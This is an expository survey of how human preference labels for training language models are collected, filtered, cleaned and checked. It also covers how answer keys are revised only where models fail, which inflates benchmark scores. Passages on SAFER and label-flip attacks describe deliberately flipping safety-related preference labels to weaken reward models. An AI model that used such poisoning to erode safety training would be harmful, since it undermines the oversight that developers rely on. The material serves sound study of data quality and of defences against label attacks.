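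*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes showing raters some items twice and checking whether they give the same answer. This avoids penalising people for different tastes, but it works well only if careful raters usually repeat their answers. If the ten people in the memory study were all careful, a careful rater repeats a choice only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for someone answering at random. The team would still learn more from repeats than from an expert check on very close pairs, but less than the paper's more optimistic examples suggest. A careless rater who follows a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer, would pass every time.

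Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, enough to notice someone answering at random but too few for fine distinctions. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency rate is 68% could easily score from about 48% to 88% by chance.

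Both papers on rater incentives also examine what happens when pay depends on these checks. If raters earn a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, they have a reason to do just enough to pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe quality directly. Quadrupling the number of checks reduces this shortfall to roughly half its size with a threshold bonus, and to about a quarter if pay instead rises in proportion to measured agreement.

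These results assume that raters answer either honestly or at random. A rater who is paid for agreeing with an expert reviewer can also guess what the reviewer will say. The rater might first choose A, remember that the reviewer likes short answers, and switch to B before submitting. Measured agreement would go up, but the label and the review would both reflect the reviewer's opinion, and the rater's own opinion would be lost. None of the incentive studies measured how often this happens. Logging changes made before submission could help a team find out, but it would reduce raters' privacy.

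### Removing raters who are inconsistent

Removing a rater affects every item that person labelled. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered inconsistent raters out of PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 18.6% of the harm verdicts flipped.

The paper's other main figure, a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings, seems to overstate the effect of filtering. In the detailed analysis, 13.19 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

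The flips come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Seventeen prompts flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Some prompts may have been so close to an even split that restricting the pool to either half changed the verdict.

There is a good case that filtering removes noise, because some raters give scores that are hard to reconcile with any coherent view. In another dataset, one rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a rater gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

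The less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average. This could reflect a shared, more permissive opinion, but it could also result from careless answers. Someone who picks numbers at random from 0 to 100 will average about 50, so they will look permissive if careful raters average 75.

Filtering may remove a minority view, partly because of how Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. By this measure, a rater who thinks all privacy prompts are equally harmful looks consistent, while one who reads each closely and finds some harmless and others dangerous looks inconsistent. The filter could therefore remove some of the most attentive raters.

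The case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes disagreement mainly to raters' lasting tendencies and to pairs of raters who regularly agreed or clashed, and less to ambiguous items. If so, a rule that removes raters who differ from the majority would repeatedly remove the same opinions.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Filtering may therefore leave the group's demographic mix roughly unchanged. Demographic data do not settle whether filtering changes the mix of opinions, because people from different backgrounds can share an opinion.

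Having raters score the same prompts twice would be a more direct test. If the raters marked for removal gave the same permissive scores again, they would probably hold a real view, while scores that varied widely would support the noise explanation. The PluriHarms raters never scored the same prompt twice, so the existing data don't allow this test. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Until a team has such evidence, it can keep the removed ratings in a separate file and report results with and without them.

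Another option is to keep every rater and adjust for how harsh each one is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a method from educational testing to 6,312 ratings that 15 raters gave to news summaries. The method separates a summary's quality from the rater's severity and use of the scale. In the raw averages, human-written summaries scored above those of two models trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, the two models scored above the human summaries and every other system.

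Many summaries had only one rater, and the researchers fitted the model separately for each summarising system, so the adjusted scores may not be fully comparable and the new ranking may not be right. But anyone with the original ratings can repeat or undo the adjustment, which is impossible once a team has deleted a rater's work.

All these methods work best when raters make mistakes independently. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction, but they have not measured this. If they are right, raters could agree closely while sharing a bias, and filtering out those who disagree would make the bias worse.

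### Labels that an AI suggests first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how much a model's suggested labels influence raters. In it, 410 people labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or already highlighted on the screen, and the researchers told one group that the suggestions came from AI.

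People who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key for testing language models, the models' measured performance also rose significantly. It rose because people had moved the answer key towards the models' suggestions, not because the models had improved.

The suggestions did not save time. In the main experiment, raters without help took about 54 seconds per excerpt and those with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, although they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Raters with suggestions reported more confidence in their work. They did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task, so those checks would not have revealed the suggestions' influence.

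Suggestions can also improve labels. In the Google experiment, translators who started with a machine's marks usually came closer to the revised human marks than those who started with unmarked text, and they took slightly less time. They were professionals looking for errors, while the raters in the conversation study were judging themes on which people reasonably differ. That may explain why suggestions helped the translators but distorted the results of the conversation study.

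Higher agreement among AI-assisted raters can mean that they stopped disagreeing about trivial matters, such as the exact moment an event begins, or that they stopped disagreeing about what the event was. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, measured these separately and logged people's edits, because a single agreement score would have mixed the two together.

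The clearest way to measure a suggestion's influence is to record the rater's answer before showing the suggestion. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) did this with medical images. Seeing the AI's answer led people to correct 184 wrong decisions and change 59 right ones to wrong, judged by the dataset's original labels. The researchers then used an independent standard set by radiologists and kept only the 27 of 50 images that were unambiguous under it. On those images, people corrected 61 decisions and changed 40 from right to wrong.

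The number of corrections for each spoiled decision fell from about three to one and a half. Some of that drop may come from leaving out 23 images, but the benefit of the AI clearly depended on which answers the researchers treated as correct. They could recount only because they had stored both decisions. The final answers alone would have shown how accurate the assisted raters were, but not which right answers they had abandoned because of the AI.

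## Cleaning preference data before training

After raters and reviewers finish, a data team prepares the labels for training and usually finds comparisons that look wrong. The team can drop a doubtful comparison, flip its label, edit one of the answers, or give the comparison more or less weight. Each choice changes what the reward model learns, and in a simple case we can calculate by how much.

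### How each change moves the learned preference

Suppose A is an answer that refuses a borderline request and B is an answer that cautiously helps with it. Raters compare answers of these two types many times, and A wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that best fits the labels is the natural logarithm of the odds, where p is A's share of the wins:

rA − rB = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

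If someone flips 10% of all labels at random, A loses 6 of its 60 wins in every 100 comparisons and gains 4 of B's 40. A's share falls to 58% and the gap to 0.323. In general, if A's original share is p and a fraction f of the labels is flipped at random, A's new share is 1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2). A's lead shrinks, but A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

Careless raters have the same effect. In the model from *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu et al.), guessing on 20% of items also lowers 60% to 58%, because half the guesses are right by chance.

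Now suppose a reviewer thinks the raters were too permissive and rechecks only the comparisons that B won. If the reviewer flips 10% of B's wins, A has 64 wins in 100 and the gap rises to 0.575. If the reviewer drops that 10% instead, A has 60 wins in 96, or 62.5%, and the gap is 0.511. Dropping a share d of B's wins adds −ln(1 − d) to the gap, or 0.105 when d is 10%, regardless of A's original win rate.

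| Change | A's share, starting from 60% | Gap | A's share, starting from 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.405 | 50% | 0 |
| Flip 10% of all labels at random | 58% | 0.323 | 50% | 0 |
| Drop 10% of all comparisons at random | 60% | 0.405 | 50% | 0 |
| Drop 10% of B's wins | 62.5% | 0.511 | 52.6% | 0.105 |
| Flip 10% of B's wins to A | 64% | 0.575 | 55% | 0.201 |

Random flips can weaken a preference that is already in the data, but they leave an even split unchanged. One-sided cleaning creates a preference where raters had none, and can do so even if every flip is correct. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons and a reviewer corrects 4 mistakes among B's wins without checking A's, A rises to 64%. If 4 of A's wins were also mistakes, correcting both sides would have left A at 60%, so the rise comes entirely from checking one side.

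Reweighting works the same way. Counting each of B's wins as nine tenths of a comparison changes the gap by as much as dropping a tenth of them. Removing a rater drops all of that person's comparisons, so the effect depends on which way the rater leaned.

Repeating a comparison also reweights it. Xu and colleagues entered each human-labelled comparison four times so that the far more numerous machine labels would not outweigh it. If a machine's labels favour A by 60 to 40 and people switch five of A's wins to B, A still leads by 55 to 45. With four copies of each corrected comparison, B leads by 60 to 55. Xu and colleagues reported that they used four copies and that one or eight worked less well. Without that record, an engineer might mistake the copies for accidental duplicates and delete them, which would undo the reweighting.

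Real datasets rarely contain the same pair a hundred times. A reward model learns whatever features predict the winner across many different pairs, so A and B here stand for types of answer. The size of the change will differ in practice, but a reviewer who consistently changes one type of label will push the scores in the same direction.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that one-sided noise is equivalent to symmetric noise in reward modelling. The argument uses the fact that swapping the order of two answers reverses the label. Shuffling the order can therefore even out a bias towards whichever answer comes first, but not a bias against cautious help, because the reviewer changes the cautious answer's wins wherever it appears on the screen.

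### Editing an answer instead of its label

Editing an answer changes what the label refers to. Suppose answer B lost to answer A because B gave the wrong dose of a medicine, and an engineer later corrects the dose but keeps the label. The file now records that someone preferred A to the corrected B, although nobody made that comparison. If the original text is gone, relabelling cannot recover what the rater saw.

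*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a sensible rule for releasing edited preference data. The team must remove personal details from prompts and answers. If that changes the basis of a preference, they plan to withhold the comparison instead of attaching the old label to altered text. The release notes must list the affected fields and the exclusions. The same rule would work for edits made for other reasons.

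Small edits to the refusals in safety training data can noticeably change a model's behavior. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates these refusals into the statement of refusal and the explanation for it. Training models on the explanations alone reduced false refusals, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and rarely made the models less safe. The researchers made this edit deliberately and described it. But their finding that the refusal statement drives false refusals suggests that an editor who shortened refusals by cutting the explanations could make a model reject more harmless requests.

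### From a reward gap to a model's behaviour

A small change in the gap can become a large change in what the trained model does. In the standard method, developers train the model to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving away from its starting point. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. At the mathematical optimum:

chance of A / chance of B = (starting chance of A / starting chance of B) × exp(gap / β)

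Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, is designed to reach the same optimum. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1 for HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to 0.5 for TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. In the table's even split, A and B each win half the comparisons. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and someone drops 10% of B's wins, the optimal model chooses A over B 74% of the time at a β of 0.1 and 55% of the time at 0.5.

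Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, but the calculation shows that an exclusion's effect depends on a setting that someone else may choose later without knowing about the exclusion.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers have tested these effects by adding errors to preference data and measuring what models learn. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results for reward models trained on HelpSteer2 with between a quarter and all of the labels replaced at random. The safety score on RewardBench was 0.885 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.878 with half and 0.743 with three quarters. It fell to about chance only when every label was random. This is roughly what the formula for symmetric noise predicts, since the remaining real labels still favor the better response.

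Errors that depend on the content of a pair seem to do more damage. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flipped label varied with features of the pair, including one related to length. As the share of flipped labels rose, every existing method tested became sharply less accurate at predicting preferences, and DPO was among the most sensitive. The two experiments used different training methods, so the type of error may not explain all of the difference between their results.

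In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped preference labels to target safety. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They identified 32 safety-related features and ranked the comparisons by how much safer the chosen answer appeared on them.

Flipping a few labels at the top of the ranking substantially lowered the reward model's safety score but hardly changed its score for ordinary chat. Dropping a few pairs from the bottom improved safety. Shi and colleagues tested reward models, not chat models trained with them. Their flips were deliberate attacks, whereas most reviewers are trying to help. But a reviewer with a consistent view of what counts as overcautious might pick out similar pairs, and a team that checked only general chat quality would probably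 not notice.

The damage from a flip also varies between pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that flipping a pair changes its contribution to the training update by an amount that does not depend on the model's current parameters. Researchers can therefore calculate before training which flips would matter most. The paper proposes removing the highest-impact pairs or giving them less weight. An auditor could use the same ranking to decide which labels to check first. However, removing pairs is itself an exclusion, and if most of the removed pairs favour B, it will push the model towards A.

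Evidence on harmful answers is more limited. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) describes models trained on a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with up to 40% of the labels flipped. The safety win rate of models trained with standard DPO fell markedly as the share of flipped labels rose. The paper reports attack success rates only for models trained on the original labels, so it does not show how many more harmful answers the flips caused.

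A developer's assumptions about label errors can greatly affect how often attacks on the trained model succeed. With Llama-3-8B, attacks from the HarmBench test set succeeded 41% of the time after standard DPO, according to one automated judge. The rate was 6% with rDPO and 61% with cDPO, two variants designed to cope with wrong labels. A second judge gave lower rates in the same order. The variants adjust for errors in different ways, so the figures do not show how many labels were wrong. But rDPO needs an estimate of the error rate, and that estimate becomes outdated if a team cleans the labels without telling the people who train the model.

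### Dropping a doubtful comparison or flipping it

Flipping keeps more data than dropping, which makes it attractive when labels are expensive. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared the two while testing 13 automated cleaning methods. In one method, six public reward models scored both answers in each comparison. If more than half scored the rejected answer higher, one version of the method dropped the comparison and the other flipped its label. Yeh and Li then trained Llama-3-8B on each resulting dataset with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores, which have no natural unit.

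| Dataset | No cleaning | Drop flagged pairs | Flip flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Five of the methods for finding bad labels had one version that dropped those labels and another that flipped them, giving 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Dropping scored higher than flipping in 16 of them. Dropping also beat leaving the data unchanged in 13, while flipping did so in 3.

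Yeh and Li explain that flipping a label helps only if the rater chose the wrong answer. When both answers are harmful, flipping the label still teaches the model to prefer a harmful answer. They also read 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. The answers to these prompts were often generic or made up, and neither was a good example to train on. Some flagged pairs were already labeled correctly, so flipping them introduced errors.

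Removing pairs did not always help, though. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that a majority of the six reward models rejected raised the score to 8.48, but removing only the pairs that all six rejected lowered it to 3.27. It is unclear why the more cautious rule would do so much worse, and individual results may be unstable.

The reward model that scored the answers was separate from the six that voted, but it could favor some of the same kinds of answers. Yeh and Li acknowledge that preference data have no ground truth, so they could not measure how many good labels each method removed. They also disclose that, for two of the five methods, they tried four cut-offs and reported the best result. A team that did the same without disclosing it would make its cleaning method look more reliable than it was.

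### Flipping the labels that a reward model rejects

Xu and colleagues got a better result from flipping labels. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels in HH-RLHF and TL;DR, then flipped every label where the model scored the rejected answer higher. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF (roughly 40,000 comparisons) and 20% in TL;DR (roughly 19,000).

To test the change, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, once on the original labels and once on the flipped ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

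| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each win rate comes from about 4,000 prompts that the models had not seen in training, so sampling error alone is about 0.8 points. The 4.7-point improvement on HH-RLHF is too large to come from the choice of prompts, but the 0.8-point improvement on TL;DR could easily be chance.

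Xu and colleagues then treated the flipped labels as the ground truth in all their experiments, which is circular. If a reward model disagrees with 25% of the labels, flipping those labels raises its agreement from 75% to 100% without anyone rereading the answers. The resulting labels will probably also be easier for later reward models to predict, because many of the labels that didn't fit the pattern are gone.

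This affects how to read Xu and colleagues' main result, that 6–7% of the human effort matched full human labelling. The human judgments came from the existing datasets after the flips, so the benchmark for "full human labelling" was a set of human labels after a reward model had changed some of them. Xu and colleagues describe all of this in an appendix. Without that description, readers would have assumed that the benchmark consisted of the raters' own choices.

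The win rates are still evidence that the flips helped, because Claude did not use the flipped labels to judge the new answers. If most of the flips had been mistakes, training on them should have made the answers worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong.

Flipping may also have strengthened the training signal by removing honest disagreement. In the earlier example, A wins 60% of the time. A reward model that has learned to prefer A will disagree with every label that favors B. If someone flips all those labels, A wins 100% of the time and the best-fitting reward gap has no upper limit. The model then learns the majority's preference more strongly, and a judge that shares this preference will favor the result, even if none of B's wins was an error. Comparing the flipped data with a version that dropped the same pairs would have helped distinguish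 these explanations.

The result may also depend on the set-up. Yeh and Li tried a very similar method on HH-RLHF, flipping the labels that fit worst with reward models trained on the same data, and the average score fell from 6.00 to 5.25. They used a larger model and scored its answers differently, which may partly explain the conflicting results. A team therefore cannot assume that flipping poorly fitting labels will help on its own data.

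A check with an outside model reduces the circularity. *PLC-DPO* (2026) presents a method that estimates, during training, the probability that each label is wrong. To test it, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in a dataset. The method gave the flipped labels an average probability of 0.473 and the untouched ones 0.197. Because untouched labels were four times as common, they still accounted for about 62% of the sum of these probabilities. Some untouched labels were probably wrong already, but a team that trusted the method too much would also change many good labels.

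The researchers then used an independent reward model to check 8,000 separate pairs that the experiment had treated as clean. It disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and more often with those their method had marked as suspicious. This is better evidence than a reward model's agreement with labels it helped to change. But two models can share a bias, so neither can show that a person's label was wrong.

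### Nineteen cleaned versions of one dataset

People who clean data by hand also reach different results, even with the same instructions. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) describes a class project in a graduate statistics course at the University of California, Berkeley, in which students cleaned records of more than 43,000 children with head injuries. All 57 students had the same documentation and advice from an emergency doctor, and 19 let the researchers use their cleaned data.

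The records had missing values and contradictions, such as a coma score that did not equal the sum of its three parts. Students had to decide whether to fill in a value, drop the patient or drop the whole variable. Some removed nearly a third of the patients, and others kept fewer than 20% of the variables.

Rewolinski and Yu applied the same published rule to all 19 cleaned versions of the data to decide which children needed a brain scan. The rate of missed serious injuries ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. Because the rule stayed the same, this more than sevenfold difference came from the cleaning.

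They also measured ordinary sampling uncertainty by redrawing patients at random from each student's data 100 times. The rates varied more between students than within any one student's redrawn samples, partly because a few students had extreme results. A team that reported only the usual margin of error could therefore have understated the uncertainty.

Students may clean less consistently than experienced engineers, and medical records differ from preference labels. But cleaning preference data requires similar decisions about incomplete answers, contradictory labels and suspicious raters, and the instructions may be less precise. Rewolinski and Yu recommend keeping several reasonable cleaned versions and checking whether the conclusion holds in each. Training a large language model on every version could be too expensive, but a team could train a small reward model on each and compare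 the results.

### An exclusion that readers can check

Published accounts of cleaning often report how many labels were changed but not in which direction. Xu and colleagues report what share of the labels they flipped, but not how many flips favoured a refusal over a helpful answer. Yeh and Li mention that RewardBench's creators removed incorrectly labelled items by hand, but do not say how many.

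*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* documents its data cleaning better than most papers, with enough detail for readers to check the totals. It reports collecting 972 judgments, not counting repeats used to measure consistency, and removing 151 (15.5%) because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour by participants. That left 821 judgments, of which 673 were preferences and 148 were ties.

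The paper does not report how many judgments were removed for each reason, what counted as abnormal, or which answers the removed judgments favoured. The total number removed still allows a rough test of one finding. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used their personal details 38.7% of the time and the one without them 41.9%. If the exclusions fell evenly across the study's conditions, the removed judgments would have had to favour personal details by more than 17 percentage points to reverse that order. A small table of removals by reason and preferred answer would have let readers check whether they did.

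## Rechecking answers only where the model and the answer key disagree

People who test a trained model also have to choose which items to recheck, and many start with the ones it failed. If they correct the answer key for those items and never recheck the ones it passed, they are using discrepant resolution. In the earlier 100-item example, this method left the score too high even though every correction was right.

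### A worked example from medical testing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical tests before companies can sell them, advises against rechecking only the results where two tests disagree. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates the problem with an invented study in which 220 people each take a new test and an established test that is sometimes wrong. The two tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%.

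The investigators then give the other 9 people a third test, called the resolver, which in this example is always right. Its result matches the new test for 8 people and the established test for 1. If the investigators correct the established test's 8 wrong results, agreement between the two tests rises to 219 people, or 99.5%.

Because the study is invented, the guidance can also give the true condition of the 211 people whom nobody retested:

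| New test | Established test | People | New test right | New test wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 165 | 6 |
| Total | | 220 | 212 | 8 |

The new test is right for 212 people, so its true accuracy is 96.4%. The original figure of 95.9% was about half a point too low. The revised figure is about three points too high because both tests gave the same wrong result for 7 people, and those results were counted as correct.

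Six of those 7 people have the condition, and both tests missed it. The new test actually misses 7 of the 51 people with the condition, or 14%. In the revised results, only 46 people seem to have it, and the new test misses 1 of them, about 2%. If people rechecked an automated grader for unsafe answers only where it disagreed with the stored labels, the grader would likewise seem to miss fewer unsafe answers than it does.

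### Why the revised score can never fall

Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the model's score but can't lower it. The score rises if the model was right and the key was wrong, and otherwise stays the same. It could fall only if someone also rechecked the answers marked correct and found one that shouldn't have been.

The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the agreement rate. On average, half of the 9 flips would come out in favour of the new test, raising agreement from 95.9% to 98.0%, although a coin flip provides no information about anyone's health. The rate would stay the same only if all nine flips came out in favour of the established test, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening.

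Revising the key can still bring a score closer to the truth. Suppose the recheck gives the model m extra correct answers, while s shared errors remain among the passes. The original score is off by the difference between m and s, and the revised score is too high by s. The revised score is closer to the truth only if m is more than twice s. In the FDA's example, m is 8 and s is 7, so the revision makes the estimate worse. An evaluator who has read only the failures knows m but not s.

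### How well the example fits AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, the test items correspond to the people in the example, the model to the new test, the answer key to the established test, and the expert who rechecks the failures to the resolver. The FDA adds that repeating either original test is not a valid way to settle a disagreement. Asking the tested model to reconsider would be equivalent to repeating the new test, and using a judge from the same model family may not be much better.

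The model and the key are less likely to share a wrong answer when a question has many possible answers. If the key to a yes-or-no question is wrong, any model that is also wrong must match it. With four options, a model that picks one of the three wrong options at random matches a wrong key a third of the time. If the answer is a long formula, a chance match is very unlikely. But the two may still share an error if the model saw the faulty key during training or learned from labels that contain the same kind of mistake.

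A formal proof or an executed test can settle a disagreement much better than an expert's opinion. It is also usually easy enough to run on every answer, so evaluators have little reason to check only the failures. But a proof checker verifies a formal statement, which may be a wrong translation of the original question, and program tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Evaluators should therefore still examine some passes by hand.

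### How often models and keys share mistakes

To measure the errors that models share with the answer key, someone has to recheck items regardless of what the models answered. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, a standard test for image classifiers. They relabelled every photograph from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect.

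An earlier estimate was half as large. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a model to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets and asked people to check them. The reviewers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average, which put the average error rate at 3.3%. For ImageNet, they confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the photographs. Northcutt and colleagues present their average as a lower bound because nobody checked the unflagged labels. The two ImageNet studies also used different definitions of an error, which may explain part of the gap.

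Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new ImageNet labels with the predictions of 103 classifiers. Of the photographs that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. Model failures are therefore a good place to look for label errors, but benchmark builders who keep only the items that models fail, to make a harder test, also collect those errors.

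However, many of the labelling errors were in answers marked correct. A typical ImageNet classifier gave the same wrong label as the key on 47% of the mislabelled photographs, about 5% of the whole set, and was marked wrong on the other 53%. These classifiers were mostly trained on ImageNet's own training labels, so they may repeat its mistakes more often than a language model would repeat those in an exam key.

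Guo also measured the effect of checking the passes. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify, and about half of them come from ImageNet. For that half, Guo first kept the original labels and added the classes found in the relabelling as accepted answers. This change could only turn failures into passes, and it raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%.

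Guo then accepted only the classes that annotators had found in each image, leaving out the 13% of images that contained no ImageNet class. The same model's score rose by 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the uncertainty range for the change included zero. The model gained credit for 26% of its former failures but lost credit for 13% of its former successes. Most of the apparent improvement disappeared once passes could become failures, though the two calculations cover slightly different images.

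### When correcting suspicious labels is enough

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) show when a selective check works. They took tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech, deliberately added errors to the labels, and trained language models on them. They then ranked the test labels by how poorly each label fitted the models' predictions, corrected the most suspicious ones, and compared each model's score on the corrected test set with its accuracy on the experts' labels.

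In one version, 5% of the labels came from individual crowd workers who had disagreed with the final label. After correction, the score was 92.9% and the true accuracy was 93.0%. In another version, about 20% of the labels were crowd workers' majority votes that experts had rejected. After correction, the score was 88.5%, but the true accuracy was 82.0%.

The second version contained more errors, which may account for some of the difference. The majority's mistakes were also more systematic, so the models could learn them in training and repeat them in the test. Selective correction worked well when the errors were individual slips, but it left the score 6.5 points too high when models had learned the same mistakes that were in the key.

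### A benchmark whose questions people relabelled in full

Yes-or-no benchmarks are especially vulnerable to shared errors. POPE tests whether models that read images report objects that are not there. It asks six questions about each of 500 photographs, each about whether a given object appears, and has three variants that differ in how the absent objects were chosen. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel every question, regardless of what any model had answered.

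They found errors in 9.3% of the "yes" answers in the key but only 1.7% of the "no" answers. They corrected the errors and removed ambiguous questions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The table shows F1 scores for four of the 17 tested models, averaged over the three variants. F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects it finds.

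| Model | F1 before | Rank before | F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8% | 11 | 88.2% | 17 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |

Models that often answer "yes" had received credit for reporting absent objects that the key wrongly marked as present. In the variant with randomly chosen absent objects, the number of times InternVL2.5-26B reported an absent object rose from 60 to 111 after the relabelling. Neuhaus and Hein could find these errors only because they had checked answers that matched the key. Rechecking only the disagreements could have raised the scores in the table, but it could not have lowered InternVL2.5-26B-MPO's score.

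### What evaluators of language models have checked

Some recent studies of language models have revised answer keys after checking only selected failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, describes a review of the multiple-choice questions that no model or only one model got right. The reviewers corrected two wrong keys in a high-school exam. That exam had 25 multiple-choice questions, so a model that had given both of the new answers would gain 8 percentage points on that part. If two or more models had matched a wrong key, the review would have skipped the question.

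*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger audit, in which physicists checked six benchmarks. On four of them, the physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Three of those four draw on public exercises, and on these the physicists blamed the question, the reference answer or the grader, rather than the model, for 148 of 152 failures. One grader had rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

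Ansari and colleagues excluded flawed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, reducing the number of physics questions from 202 to 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. They report both scores and note that the two are not always based on the same questions.

Shared errors probably explain little of this rise, since two wrong formulas rarely match by chance. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about condensed matter, the team did not limit its review to the model's failures, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Together, these points are strong evidence that the old keys understated the model's ability, though the revised scores on the other four benchmarks could be somewhat high.

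Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the physicists read only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. If GPT-5.6-Sol matched a wrong key, the question stayed in with that key, and another model that answered correctly still lost credit. On PHYBench, one of the four benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last of three models to first. It led by only 0.3 points, and the team had also replaced a grader that failed to recognise equivalent formulas, so the selection of questions may have had little to do with the change in rank.

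Chong and colleagues warn of a similar problem when people use a model to find label errors. Cleaning a benchmark this way may favour models similar to the one that flagged the errors, so they advise against it for data meant to compare different model families. They did not measure the size of this effect.

### A review of disagreements between people and AI judges

A person and an AI judge can also disagree, with the answer key influencing both. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), six medical experts judged whether models' answers to open-ended exam questions were correct. A senior physician then reviewed 74 cases in which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges, plus 15 control cases that all six experts had assessed.

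The team dropped 3 of the 74 cases because the official answer conflicted with current medical knowledge. In 20 of the remaining 71, the model had answered a reasonable reading of the question that the key did not cover. Human experts accepted 19 of these answers, while the AI judges usually rejected answers that did not match the key. The seven AI judges all relied on the same key, so their judgments were not independent, and their unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems.

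Lasik and colleagues used this review to explain the disagreements, not to raise a model's score, and the selection of cases suits that purpose. But the 3 in 74 figure cannot be used to estimate how many official answers are out of date, because the physician did not review a random sample of cases where the expert and the judges agreed. The experts' first pass gives a broader view, because they set aside 167 of 1,200 items as unclear or invalid whether or not the AI judges agreed with their answers.

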